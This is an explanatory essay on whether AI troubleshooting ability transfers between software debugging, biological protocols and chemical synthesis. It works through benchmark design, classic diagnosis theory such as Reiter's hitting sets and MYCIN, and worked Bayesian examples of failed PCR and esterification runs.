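# Does AI troubleshooting skill transfer between software, biological protocols and chemical synthesis?

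## The question and why evaluators ask it

Troubleshooting means finding out why something didn't work as expected and fixing it. In software, this is called debugging. Biologists troubleshoot when an experiment gives no result, and chemists when a synthesis gives too little product or the wrong one. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now attempt all three, and companies and governments test them on each separately. A model that improves at debugging often improves at explaining failed experiments too. Both improvements may come from a single ability, or each may depend on knowledge of its own field.

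### Three failures and the stages they share

A shopping program adds up five items at £10 each and returns £40. A student runs a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA, and finds no copies. Another student heats an acid with an alcohol to make a fruit-scented compound (esterification) and collects a third of the expected amount. Each of these results is a symptom, and whatever caused it is the fault. Working back from the symptom to the fault looks much the same in all three cases.

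| Stage | Program | PCR | Esterification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe the symptom | The total is £10 short | No DNA of the right length appears | The yield is a third of what it should be |
| Propose causes | A skipped item; a price read as zero; a stray discount | A missing reagent; damaged DNA; a temperature too high for the primers, the short DNA pieces that mark where copying starts, to attach | Too little heating; too little catalyst; wrong proportions; product lost in washing |
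| Choose a check | Print each price as the program adds it: only four appear | Try DNA and primers known to work in the same mix: copies appear | Heat for longer and test before washing: there is little ester and the amount no longer rises |
| Locate the fault | The loop stops one item early | Copies appear at a lower temperature, so the setting was too high | The notebook shows equal amounts of acid and alcohol, where the procedure calls for extra acid |
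| Repair | Correct the end of the loop | Lower the setting | Use the extra acid |
| Verify | Rerun this basket and several others | Repeat the run beside a blank with no DNA in it | Repeat the synthesis and weigh the product |

Fault localisation means identifying the line, step, reagent or condition that caused a failure. It is distinct from repair, because a programmer can remove a symptom without finding the fault. For example, if a program leaves the last item out of a bill, adding £10 to every total gives the right answer when that item costs £10 but not when it costs £12.

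*Learning to Troubleshoot* (Jonassen and Hung, 2006) reviews research on how mechanics, electricians, physicians and others troubleshoot, and describes a sequence close to the one in the table. It adds a first step, building a mental model of how the system behaves when working properly, and a last step, remembering the case. It also stresses that the sequence loops, since a troubleshooter who rules out one cause goes back to propose another.

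Each turn of that loop takes a programmer seconds, the PCR student a few hours and the chemistry student most of an afternoon. A programmer can therefore recover quickly from bad guesses, and so can a model that can run the code. Someone working in a laboratory has to do more of the thinking before each check.

### How evaluators test models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects to treating this score as the ability itself. The questions may have been in the model's training data, the answer key may contain mistakes, and a trivial rewording can change the score. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a measurement matches what it is supposed to measure. It matters here because two benchmarks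 labelled "troubleshooting" can measure rather different things.

Evaluators usually test troubleshooting in laboratory work by planting an error in a protocol, the written step-by-step procedure for an experiment. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than 1,900 biology research tasks, includes 125 questions of this type, called ProtocolQA2. Hired experts changed a detail in each protocol, such as the incubation temperature, so that the experiment would unambiguously fail. The model receives the scenario and the failed result and must identify the error that caused it. The PCR case in the table would fit this format with almost no editing.

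Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark because they only require an answer key, but a model that guesses among four options will score 25% on average. Open-ended questions remove the options, so a person or a second language model must judge each answer against a key or a rubric, which is a list of points that a good answer should contain. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses language models to mark its troubleshooting questions, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes checking these automatic markers as a continuing concern.

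Evaluators don't need a judge for software, because they can run the repaired program and see whether it passes its tests. Laurent and colleagues do something similar for a few molecular biology tasks by simulating a PCR with the primers that the model designed. No such simulation exists for most failed experiments, so the only real way to verify a proposed fix is to repeat the experiment.

Question format affects scores a lot. Models' accuracy fell by 26% to 46% between the older LAB-Bench and LABBench2, and Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to open answers and more realistic settings. Formats also differ in how many of the six stages they cover. A planted-error question supplies the symptom and ends once the model has named the fault, so the model never chooses a check or tests a repair. *LabCompiler* (2026) presents a broader test, in which the system gets a faulty protocol with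 no answer options and must find and repair the defects without changing anything else. The planted defects include incubation at 4°C instead of 37°C and reagent quantities that don't match the number of samples prepared. Other errors come from protocols that student teams wrote for iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. These natural errors are useful because, as *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) points out, errors that an expert invents for a test may not resemble those that occur in working laboratories.

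A debugging test in which the model can run the code covers all six stages, while ProtocolQA2 covers only the middle ones. A gap between scores on the two tests may therefore be due entirely to this difference in coverage rather than to the difference between software and biology.

Evaluators also need an expert baseline to interpret scores. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company made one for TroubleshootingBench, its own test of biological protocols. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had personally used and three questions on each. Twelve other PhD experts then took the test, and OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as its threshold. AISI's baselines for troubleshooting questions are 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry, so a model that beats the experts on these tests has outscored people who got most of the questions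 wrong. AISI reports that the best models it had tested, in a survey covering releases up to October 2025, scored almost 90% higher than experts in relative terms.

Refusals can also distort scores, because a model that declines to answer loses the mark whether or not it knows the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 63.33% on 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (practical knowledge that people gain by doing the work and seldom write down). The score rises to 90% if every refusal is counted as correct. The expert threshold is 80%, so whether the model passes depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. The 90% figure is an upper bound, and the model's true ability lies somewhere between the two scores.

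### Three things that "the skill transfers" can mean

The weakest claim is that models that score well on debugging also tend to score well on biological protocols and chemical syntheses. An evaluator can check this by collecting scores from many models and computing correlations. There is plenty of evidence for such correlations among benchmarks in general. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an analysis of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, in which a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, accounted for 75% of the variance. But there are exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a test of writing code and a test of hard general knowledge, though some correlations in that analysis may rest on as few as five models.

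A stronger claim is that extra practice at debugging alone would improve a model's answers about failed PCRs. This is transfer in the strict sense, and testing it requires comparing the same model before and after the practice. Among people, such transfer is hard to get even within one trade. Jonassen and Hung cite studies in which trainees who learned a fixed sequence of actions did better only on the task they had practised, while trainees who learned how the system was built transferred more of what they learned to other tasks.

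The strongest claim is that a model uses the same internal process to troubleshoot in all three fields. Supporting it requires evidence from inside the model. For example, researchers could disable whatever the model uses to locate a program bug. If the model then became much worse at diagnosing a failed PCR but kept its general knowledge of biology, they would have a reason to believe the claim.

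Correlated scores are far from enough to support the claim about training. Suppose a developer releases a model that is larger than the last one and trained on more code, biology and chemistry, and all three scores rise. The biology score might have risen just as much without the extra code. Kearns finds this kind of problem in the data, where the dominant factor that standard methods extract from benchmark scores looks like a proxy for model size. Release date has a similar effect. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) treats it as one of the most important variables in any comparison of models, partly because older benchmarks become saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between models.

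A successful training experiment would not prove a shared mechanism either. Models asked what went wrong with a protocol tend to list several possible changes, so Laurent and colleagues had to add an instruction to return only one. Practice at debugging might teach a model to commit to a single answer, which could raise its ProtocolQA2 score without improving its diagnoses.

### Why evaluators care

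A novice with correct instructions can still get stuck at the first failed step. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main bottlenecks for a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat is learning laboratory skills, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", and it runs four tests aimed at them. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly states that a model needs far more than knowledge to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher gives. In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is at best weak evidence that the model helped, since a determined novice would probably both ask more questions and do better anyway.

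Measuring laboratory troubleshooting directly takes a lot of expert time. A specialist has to write each question, others have to review it, and a panel of experts has to answer it. Software debugging is easier to test, because an evaluator can run thousands of tasks overnight and repeat them for every new version of a model. Much of the laboratory material is also unpublished. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. OpenAI has never published its 60-question set, which keeps the answers out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking the questions.

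Good tests also become less useful as models improve. TroubleshootingBench took a lot of expert labour to build and gave about a year of useful measurement. In August 2025, every model OpenAI tried on it scored below the 36.4% threshold. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as correct, and OpenAI was considering whether to retire the test because it might be near saturation.

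Chemistry gets the least attention of the three fields. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both biology and chemistry. This is a reasonable way to allocate effort, but the results indicate chemical ability only if models that are better at biology also tend to be better at chemistry. OpenAI's assessment of its models therefore already assumes that the two fields share some skill.

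If debugging scores tracked laboratory troubleshooting closely, evaluators could use them as an easy-to-run early warning of laboratory skill. If they do not, relying on them would raise false alarms about models with extra training in code, and could miss models with extra training in biology that are mediocre at code.

### Two hypotheses and a mixture

The general-skill hypothesis is that troubleshooting is mostly method. A good troubleshooter keeps several possible causes in mind, picks the check that best distinguishes them, and drops a favourite theory when the result contradicts it. If the hypothesis is right, someone who can do this in one field can do it in any other, given a modest amount of background knowledge. Jonassen and Hung describe strategies that fit this hypothesis, such as split-half, in which the troubleshooter tests the middle of a system to learn which half contains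 the fault, then halves again. They also cite research in which skilled troubleshooters coped better outside their own specialty because they understood how the parts of a system work together.

According to the domain-knowledge hypothesis, everyone knows to check the likeliest cause first, and the hard part is knowing which cause that is. Most of the human evidence in Jonassen and Hung supports this view. People diagnose failures most often by recalling earlier cases, and general strategies such as split-half play only a minor part in real work. One author's car mechanic asked two questions and correctly blamed the air-flow meter, because that part often fails in that type of car. Instructors who taught radar theory could not transfer their skills from one radar system to another, even though two radar systems are much more alike than software and PCR.

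The human evidence may not apply to language models, though. A mechanic's knowledge is scarce because it comes from years of working on particular cars. A model has been trained on textbooks, manuals and forum posts in all three fields, and if it knows enough about each, good and poor models could differ mainly in their troubleshooting method. The counter-argument is that the most important laboratory knowledge is tacit, so little of it reached the training data, whereas programmers have documented an enormous number of bugs and fixes.

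A mixed hypothesis, between these two, is that troubleshooters search with a general method but use knowledge of the field to identify candidate causes and interpret each result. Split-half shows how method and knowledge depend on each other. It works well for the shopping program, where one can print the running total halfway through. But one has to know some biology to see that it is of little use for the PCR, where everything happens in one closed tube.

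A small piece of evidence from AI agents is compatible with the mixture. *Operon-S1* (2026) describes a controller that steers agents through long biomedical tasks. Its developers kept the same surrounding software for protocol troubleshooting but gave the controller a separate profile, because the work needs different judgements from computational analysis. A model scored about 7 percentage points higher on ProtocolQA2 with that profile than with the default set-up, with an interval of roughly 1 to 13 points. Guidance fitted to the laboratory therefore seems to help, but the gain is modest and does not show how much of the remaining performance came from skills the model would also use to troubleshoot a program.

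The hypotheses predict different results when a model is trained only on debugging and then tested on failed PCRs and failed esterifications. If troubleshooting is a general skill, both scores should rise by a large part of the gain in debugging. If it is all domain knowledge, neither score should change. If it is a mix of the two, the model should get better at choosing what to check next but improve little on questions where it has never learned that the fault is possible.

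## Separating diagnostic method from subject knowledge

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists wanted to write one diagnostic program and use it for every subject, so they had to separate the method of diagnosis from knowledge of the thing being diagnosed. We can use their work to identify fairly precisely which part of troubleshooting could be common to software, PCR and chemical synthesis.

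### A general theory of diagnosis

Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) gives the clearest definition of the shared part. It treats a system as a list of components, any of which may be faulty, and a system description, which states in logic how each component behaves when it works and how the components connect. An observation is a set of logical statements about what the system did. If the observation contradicts what the description predicts when every component works, at least one component is faulty. A diagnosis is a set of components that removes the contradiction if we assume they are faulty and the rest work, and no component can be dropped from the set without the contradiction returning.

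One of Reiter's examples is a circuit with three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Each multiplier receives a 2 and a 3, so each should output 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. A2 does output 12, but A1 outputs 10.

Reiter finds the diagnoses using conflict sets, which are groups of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. M1, M2 and A1 form one, because if all three worked, A1 would read 12 instead of 10. M1, M3, A1 and A2 form another. If M1 and A1 both work, M2 must have put out 4, since 6 + 4 = 10. If M3 also works, A2 receives 4 from M2 and 6 from M3, so a working A2 would read 10. It reads 12, so at least one of the four is faulty.

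Every diagnosis must include at least one component from each conflict set. A set of components that does this is called a hitting set, and Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets, meaning those that would miss a conflict set if any component were removed. This circuit has four: A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 with M3, and M2 with A2. M2 alone is not a diagnosis, because a wrong output from M2 would have made both adders' outputs wrong unless a second fault cancelled the error.

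The procedure is not specific to electronics. One of Reiter's sample statements for a system description is that an adult's heart normally beats between 70 and 90 times a minute. For the PCR, the components could be the template (the DNA to be copied), the enzyme that copies it and the temperature setting, and the description would state that copies appear when none of the three is faulty. For the shopping program, the components could be the loop, the price lookup and the discount routine. Researchers still use these definitions. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022), for example, relies on the same link between conflicts and hitting sets.

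However, the theory requires an existing description of the system. For the circuit, this takes a few lines. For a PCR, nobody has written down everything that must be true for copies to appear, and much of it is tacit. Reiter also leaves out rules of thumb, such as which part usually fails when a particular symptom appears. He calls reliance on such rules the experiential approach, and Jonassen and Hung's mechanic used it to find the faulty air-flow meter. The theory therefore proves that a common method is possible, but not that the method is the hard part of troubleshooting.

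### Choosing the next measurement

Four diagnoses are still possible, so the troubleshooter needs another measurement to narrow them down. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), that chooses which measurement to make. GDE starts from the probability that each component fails and calculates how probable each remaining diagnosis is. It then compares every measurement it could request and picks the one expected to leave the least uncertainty about which diagnosis is correct.

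Entropy measures the uncertainty as H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each diagnosis and the sum covers all of them. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and two equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of one bit. If each component of the circuit fails independently one time in a hundred, and only the four diagnoses above are considered, the two single faults are far more likely than the two double faults, and the entropy is about 1.08 bits. Measuring the output of M1 would be expected to reduce it to 0.08 bits, because the reading should be 4 if M1 is faulty and 6 if A1 is. Measuring the output of M2 would leave one bit, because the reading should be 6 under both of the likely diagnoses.

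The only part of GDE that changes between subjects is the function that predicts what should happen if given components work. De Kleer and Williams say their account covers tasks such as debugging programs and modelling biological systems. But they tested GDE on digital circuits, and several of its assumptions suit circuits much better than laboratory work.

GDE assumes that every measurement takes the same time and effort. That is nearly true in the shopping program, but in the esterification one check may take a minute and another an afternoon. Later researchers relaxed this assumption. In *Optimized Measurements in Sequential Diagnosis*, Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin weigh the effort a check takes as well as the number of checks still to come. GDE also assumes that measuring does not disturb the system and that faults don't come and go. But a student who opens a PCR tube to take a sample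 may contaminate it, and many experiments fail one day and work the next.

The number of faults also matters. Reiter shows that a troubleshooter can safely eliminate causes one at a time if there is only one fault. With several faults, a measurement can rule out every current diagnosis and produce new ones that include more faults. Benchmark questions with a single planted error therefore allow one-at-a-time elimination, which may fail in the lab. A student with an inactive enzyme and a wrong temperature can correct the temperature, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the original temperature was fine.

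### Emptying and refilling MYCIN

Another group of researchers, at Stanford, had already put this separation into practice in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. They wrote the medical knowledge as if-then rules and kept it apart from the inference engine, the part of the program that chained rules together and asked the doctor for missing facts. They believed that replacing the medical rules with rules about another subject would produce a working adviser on that subject.

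Bill van Melle began to test this in the autumn of 1974, as *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* recounts. He used the service manual of a 1975 Pontiac to write fifteen rules for finding faults in the car's horn circuit. Under one rule, the relay needs replacing if the horn is dead, the relay clicks when the driver presses the button, and a test lamp stays dark at a certain terminal. The engine accepted the new rules, and the project grew into EMYCIN ("Essential MYCIN"), the program without its medical knowledge.

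The horn was an easy case because its rules involved no uncertainty, so most of MYCIN's code for weighing evidence went unused. Van Melle also found that parts of the supposedly general code were still specific to medicine. It sometimes used the word "organism" to mean "cause".

*PUFF* (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983) reports a more serious trial, in which the researchers gave EMYCIN 64 rules for interpreting lung-function tests. They adjusted the rules on 107 old cases until their collaborating physician was satisfied, then froze the program and tested it on 144 new cases. Its severity ratings for each disease were within one grade of that physician's in 96% of comparisons and of an outside physician's in 89%. The two physicians agreed with each other 92% of the time. The program, built on an engine designed for infections, therefore agreed with each lung specialist about as often as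 they agreed with each other.

This result is easy to overinterpret. Aikins and colleagues evaluated a version that had been rewritten in BASIC to run on the hospital's own computer and had grown to 400 rules. It never had to choose which check to run, because the laboratory had already made all the measurements. They attribute the program's success to a careful match of task, subject and researchers. They had picked a narrow field in which a single laboratory produced most of the data, whereas MYCIN's results often suffered because it contained no information about other diseases its patients had.

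Developers could reuse EMYCIN's inference engine in a new subject, but it could not diagnose anything until they added rules for that subject. For example, PUFF could not use MYCIN's rules about infections. The engine was also closer to a general ability to apply rules than to a method for finding out what went wrong. Other developers used it to build SACON, which advised engineers on using structural-analysis software and did not diagnose faults.

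Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, explains why. He had tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach students and found that much of the diagnostic strategy was hidden in them. Under one rule, for example, if a patient was over 17 and an alcoholic, a certain bacterium might be the cause of the infection. The age condition was there to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, and had no causal connection with the bacterium. MYCIN also had no procedure for pursuing a hypothesis, so it considered possible organisms in whatever order its developers had entered the rules. When van Melle removed the rules, he therefore also removed much of the diagnostic method.

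Clancey and his colleagues then rebuilt the program as NEOMYCIN, writing the diagnostic strategy as a separate set of rules that did not depend on medicine, including when to group competing hypotheses and how to tell them apart (Clancey and Letsinger, *NEOMYCIN*). HERACLES, the general version, kept this strategy without the medical facts. Thompson and Clancey (1986), in *A Qualitative Modeling Shell for Process Diagnosis*, evaluated Caster, which applied a reusable shell of this kind to sandcasting, the making of metal parts in sand moulds. This is better evidence for a portable diagnostic method than EMYCIN was, because a diagnostic strategy moved from medicine to the foundry. However, people had to separate the strategy from the medical knowledge by hand, which took years.

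### A failed PCR in numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows which part of a diagnosis is method and which is subject knowledge. A student's PCR gives no product. From experience with this protocol, she assigns prior probabilities (priors) of 0.5 to a bad template, 0.2 to a dead enzyme and 0.3 to a wrong annealing temperature (the temperature at which the primers attach). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that exactly one of these causes is at work.

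As a control, she repeats the reaction with the same enzyme, primers and temperature but a template that has worked before, and this fails too. If her own template were the only problem, the control should have worked, so she puts the chance of failure in that case at 0.05. A dead enzyme would nearly always make the control fail (0.95), and so would a wrong temperature (0.9). These three figures are the likelihoods. To apply Bayes' rule, she multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of these products, which gives the posterior, the probability of each cause after the result.

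| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a failed control | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad template | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Dead enzyme | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.39 |
| Wrong annealing temperature | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.56 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.485 | 1.00 |

Her favourite explanation has dropped from 50% to 5%. The temperature is now the most likely cause and the enzyme is only slightly less likely, so the sensible next step is a check that distinguishes between them, such as running the control again at a lower temperature.

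On the same numbers, the control was worth running because it was expected to reduce the entropy of her three causes from 1.49 bits to 0.83, averaged over both possible results. If she had repeated her original reaction unchanged, it would very probably have failed whichever cause was right, and the entropy would have stayed at 1.49. Reiter proves the logical version of this, that a measurement that contradicts no diagnosis adds no information.

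A student who is just as good at Bayes' rule but does not know what the control isolates has no reason to think a failed control is more likely under one cause than another. He therefore gives all three causes the same likelihood, say 0.6. The products are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.18, which sum to 0.60, so the posteriors are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the same as his priors. Any other shared likelihood would cancel in the same way. He applied the rule correctly but learned nothing from the control, so he still blames the template and spends the next day preparing fresh DNA.

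A third student knows what the control isolates but ignores the result because she is attached to the bad-template theory, so she too prepares fresh DNA. Grading only the final answer can't distinguish her from the student who lacked the knowledge. An evaluator could tell them apart by asking each one beforehand what the control would do if the template were bad, or by telling them how likely the control's result is under each explanation and checking whether their answers improve.

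Knowledge also determines which causes appear in the table. If the machine's heating block is broken but the student has never heard of that happening, she effectively gives that cause a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Good method may help her notice that none of her explanations fits, but it won't supply the missing one.

### The same steps for the program and the esterification

The same calculation applies to the shopping program whose total is £10 short. Suppose the programmer assigns prior probabilities of 0.4 to a skipped item, 0.3 to a price read as zero and 0.3 to a stray discount. He prints the prices, and only four of the five appear. The probability of this result is 0.98 if the loop skips an item, but 0.02 under either of the other causes, because five lines would print even if one of them read zero. This single check raises the probability of a skipped item from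 0.4 to 0.97, and the programmer could work out the likelihoods by reading the code.

For the esterification, suppose the priors are 0.35 for too little heating, 0.15 for too little catalyst, 0.2 for wrong proportions and 0.3 for product lost in washing. After longer heating, and before washing, the mixture contains little ester and the amount has stopped rising. With too little heating or catalyst, the amount should still be rising slowly, so the likelihoods of this result are perhaps 0.05 and 0.1 respectively. If the product were being lost in washing, there should be plenty of ester at this point, so that likelihood is also about 0.05. Wrong proportions fit the result well, with a likelihood of 0.9, and their probability rises from 0.2 to 0.79.

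That last likelihood depends on knowing that esterification is reversible. The reaction stops when its forward and backward directions balance, and extra acid moves the balance towards the ester. Someone who believes that every reaction runs until the ingredients are used up has no reason to connect a plateau with the proportions. The multiplication is the same as for the program, but the student must already know the chemistry to estimate these likelihoods and can't learn it by looking at the flask.

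Software differs from the other two fields because a program's code describes most of the system, though not what its author intended, and a model can read it. A written protocol leaves out much more. Success on debugging tests may therefore depend more on careful reading and good method, and success on laboratory tests more on subject knowledge, even if both involve the same six stages.

### What each hypothesis predicts

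A toy model helps turn the general-skill, domain-knowledge and mixed hypotheses into predictions. Let k be the chance that an AI model has the knowledge a question requires, meaning that it considers the right cause and understands the check. Let m be the chance that, given this knowledge, it reasons correctly to the answer. If a correct answer requires both knowledge and reasoning, and guessing never works, the AI model's expected score is k × m.

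Under the general-skill hypothesis, k is close to 1 for every serious model in all three fields, so models differ mainly in m. Under the domain-knowledge hypothesis, every serious model already reasons well enough, and models differ in k, separately for each field. In the mixture, both k and m vary.

| Evidence | General skill | Domain knowledge | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical errors | The same in all three fields: settling on the first plausible cause, ignoring a contrary result, choosing an uninformative check | Different in each field: missing causes and wrong expectations about what a check would show | Both kinds, with more missing causes where the fault is obscure |
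| Effect of supplying the relevant facts | Small | Large | Large on obscure faults, small on familiar ones |
| Correlations across models | High between all three troubleshooting tests | Higher between a troubleshooting test and a knowledge test in the same field | Moderate, and lower for obscure faults |
| Effect of training on debugging alone | Similar gains in all three | A gain in debugging only | Gains in proportion to what the model knows |

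Errors of method can be hard to recognise. A model that lists several possible changes to a protocol may have weighed the causes badly, or the question may not have included enough information to tell them apart.

The last row of the table follows from the multiplication. Suppose practice at debugging raises m from 0.6 to 0.9. In software, where k is about 1, the score rises from 60% to 90%. On routine PCR questions, where k is 0.9, it rises nearly as much, from 54% to 81%. On obscure failed syntheses, where k is 0.3, it rises only from 18% to 27%. From the same improvement in method, an evaluator who tested only the PCR questions would conclude that troubleshooting is a general skill, while one who tested only the syntheses would conclude that it hardly transfers. A training experiment therefore needs questions of varying obscurity and a separate test of whether the model knows the relevant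 facts.

Correlations have a similar weakness because they depend on which models the evaluator compares. Among models with strong biology knowledge, differences in PCR troubleshooting come mostly from diagnostic method (m), so PCR scores should correlate closely with debugging scores. Adding a few models with much weaker biology knowledge could lower the correlation, even if the other models' performance stayed the same. The correlation could also rise over time if each new generation has more knowledge and the gaps between models close, making the fields look more alike than they did a few years earlier.

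Holding general ability constant doesn't fully solve the problem. A partial correlation measures how closely two scores are related after accounting for a third variable. A large one between debugging and protocol troubleshooting would suggest that they share something beyond general ability. A partial correlation near zero is harder to interpret. It could mean that troubleshooting is all domain knowledge, or that m is simply general reasoning, so that removing general ability also removed the shared skill. In the second case, debugging could still help to predict laboratory skill, but no better than any other good test of reasoning. EMYCIN suggests that this is a real possibility, since its portable part served for advice as well as for diagnosis. Clancey later complained that "diagnosis" was too general a label to describe what such programs know.

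### Whether large models separate the two at all

All of this assumes that method and knowledge are separate, which may not be true of a language model. MYCIN had a file of rules that van Melle could remove. A language model has a single set of numerical weights, trained on text that mixes method and knowledge. For example, a forum answer about a failed PCR might advise running a known template first because old template is the usual cause. That advice combines a general strategy, a fact about what a control isolates and a prior probability, and training doesn't require the model to store them separately. Even MYCIN's developers, who tried to keep method and knowledge separate, wrote much of the strategy into the medical rules.

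If the objection is right, k and m describe a model's behaviour and not its parts. The strongest claim about transfer, that one internal process serves all three fields, would then probably be false. The weaker claims could still be true. Practice at debugging might still improve answers about protocols, but the improvement would be largest for protocol questions that look like program bugs and would shrink as the resemblance decreased.

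Some protocol errors are like software bugs and can be found without knowing any biology. In *LabCompiler*'s test, a careful reader can catch the mismatched reagent quantities by multiplication. Catching the wrong incubation temperature requires knowing what the step is for, because 4°C and 37°C are both ordinary in a laboratory. A general diagnostic method that is separable from subject knowledge should help a model with both errors, provided the model knows the biology, whereas a method tangled up with subject knowledge would help mostly with the quantities. Evaluators could check this by marking in advance which questions a reader can answer from the protocol alone. If they report only an overall score, a model that has become better at catching arithmetic errors will appear to have become better at biology.

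## Measuring debugging in software

Debugging scores can reflect a similar mixture of skills. Most debugging tests count how often a model's repaired program works, but a model can repair a program without working out what was wrong, by rewriting all of it or recalling the fix from its training data. Comparing debugging with laboratory troubleshooting therefore requires checking which skills each test measures.

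### Repairs that pass unit tests

Debugging benchmarks usually give a model some code and check its changes with unit tests, short programs that test whether the code behaves correctly. SWE-bench, released in 2023, does this with real projects, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Each task is based on a resolved issue (a bug report or a feature request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the developers' fix, and writes its own fix. This must pass every test in two groups, those that the old code failed and those that it already passed. The model never sees these tests. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen after expert engineers reviewed 1,699 and rejected those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

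In some SWE-bench tasks, the issue already contains much of the diagnosis. One issue identifies both the condition under which a mathematical function misses the root x = 0 and the missing check for that condition, so the model only has to write the check. In another task, the model has to add a feature that lets a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. A SWE-bench score therefore measures software engineering in general, of which troubleshooting is only a part.

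An incorrect patch can also pass unit tests by luck. For example, if every basket in the tests ends with a £10 item, a patch that adds £10 to every total in the shopping program could pass.

Breaking the pass rate down by type of bug makes it more informative. *MLDebugging* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) did this for Python programs that combine several software libraries. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, repaired 58.7% of the programs overall. It fixed 76.3% of the bugs caused by a wrong parameter setting, but only 23.8% of those caused by the programmer misunderstanding the requirement. The models are old, but the pattern makes sense, since a program's code doesn't show what the programmer was supposed to build.

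### Finding the faulty line

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored the stages of debugging separately in *RepoDebug*. They planted errors in code from real projects in eight programming languages, and each model had to name the type of error, give the line numbers and write a repair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model overall, had scores that differed widely between these stages.

| Planted error | Named the type | Found at least one faulty line | Repaired the code |
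|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, such as a missing bracket | 54.2% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Reference, such as a call to the wrong function | 39.9% | 11.7% | 9.5% |
| Logic, such as a reversed condition | 51.2% | 6.9% | 4.8% |
| Two to four errors at once | 3.7% | 24.8% | 0.1% |

For single errors, the model named the error type several times as often as it found the line. This gap is partly a result of how Liu and colleagues defined the two scores. To name the type, the model only had to choose from a list of 22 in the prompt, so it could correctly report a missing comma without finding where in a long file the comma should go.

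When a file contains several errors, models locate an error more often than they name the error type. To name the type, the model has to say how many errors the file contains, while finding any one faulty line counts as a correct location. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found all the faulty lines in only 0.1% of these files. Some weaker models also located the error more often than they named its type in files with a single error.

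Comparing the last two columns is more useful. For single errors, the repair rate is only slightly below the location rate, which suggests that finding the line was hard and correcting it was fairly easy. An evaluator who scored only the repair would see a low number without knowing which stage caused it.

The test has two drawbacks as a measure of diagnosis today. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well current models perform. More than half of the planted errors are syntax errors, which a programmer would normally find by running the code and reading the error message. Liu and colleagues found that only about 5% of their planted bugs let the code run without failing immediately.

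### Necessary and unnecessary edits

A more recent test, PDB (*Precise Debugging Benchmark*, 2026), still runs the repaired program but also checks which of the model's edits were necessary. Its developers took working programs from existing coding tests and had language models insert one-line bugs. They kept a bug only if it made the program fail its unit tests, then combined up to four bugs in a program, at least three lines apart. They removed tasks that nearly every model solved perfectly.

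To find out whether a model has fixed a particular bug, the evaluator starts from the faulty program, applies the known repairs for all the other bugs and the model's edit for this one, and runs the tests. For bug i, let f be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Let e be the smallest number of the model's edited lines that still fixes the bug, and d the number of lines in the known repair. If the model edited ℓ lines in total and the program had n bugs, the two scores are:

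precision = (1/ℓ) × Σ fᵢ × min(eᵢ, dᵢ + 2)

recall = (1/n) × Σ fᵢ

Recall is the share of bugs that the model fixed. Precision is roughly the share of the lines it edited that were needed for the repair, allowing two extra lines per bug. Suppose a model corrects the end of the loop in the shopping program and also rewrites seven lines that worked. The program passes its tests and recall is 100%, but precision is 12.5%, because only one of the eight edited lines was needed.

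Pass rates and precision can rank models in opposite orders. GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76.1% of the tasks with a precision of 39.7%, even though the prompt told it to make minimal edits. Qwen3-Coder-480B passed fewer, 70.3%, but with a precision of 65.8%. Newer models show a similar gap. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B passed 73.8% of tasks with a precision of 51.0%. In the paper's main comparison, its pass rate was 72.9% and its precision 49.8%.

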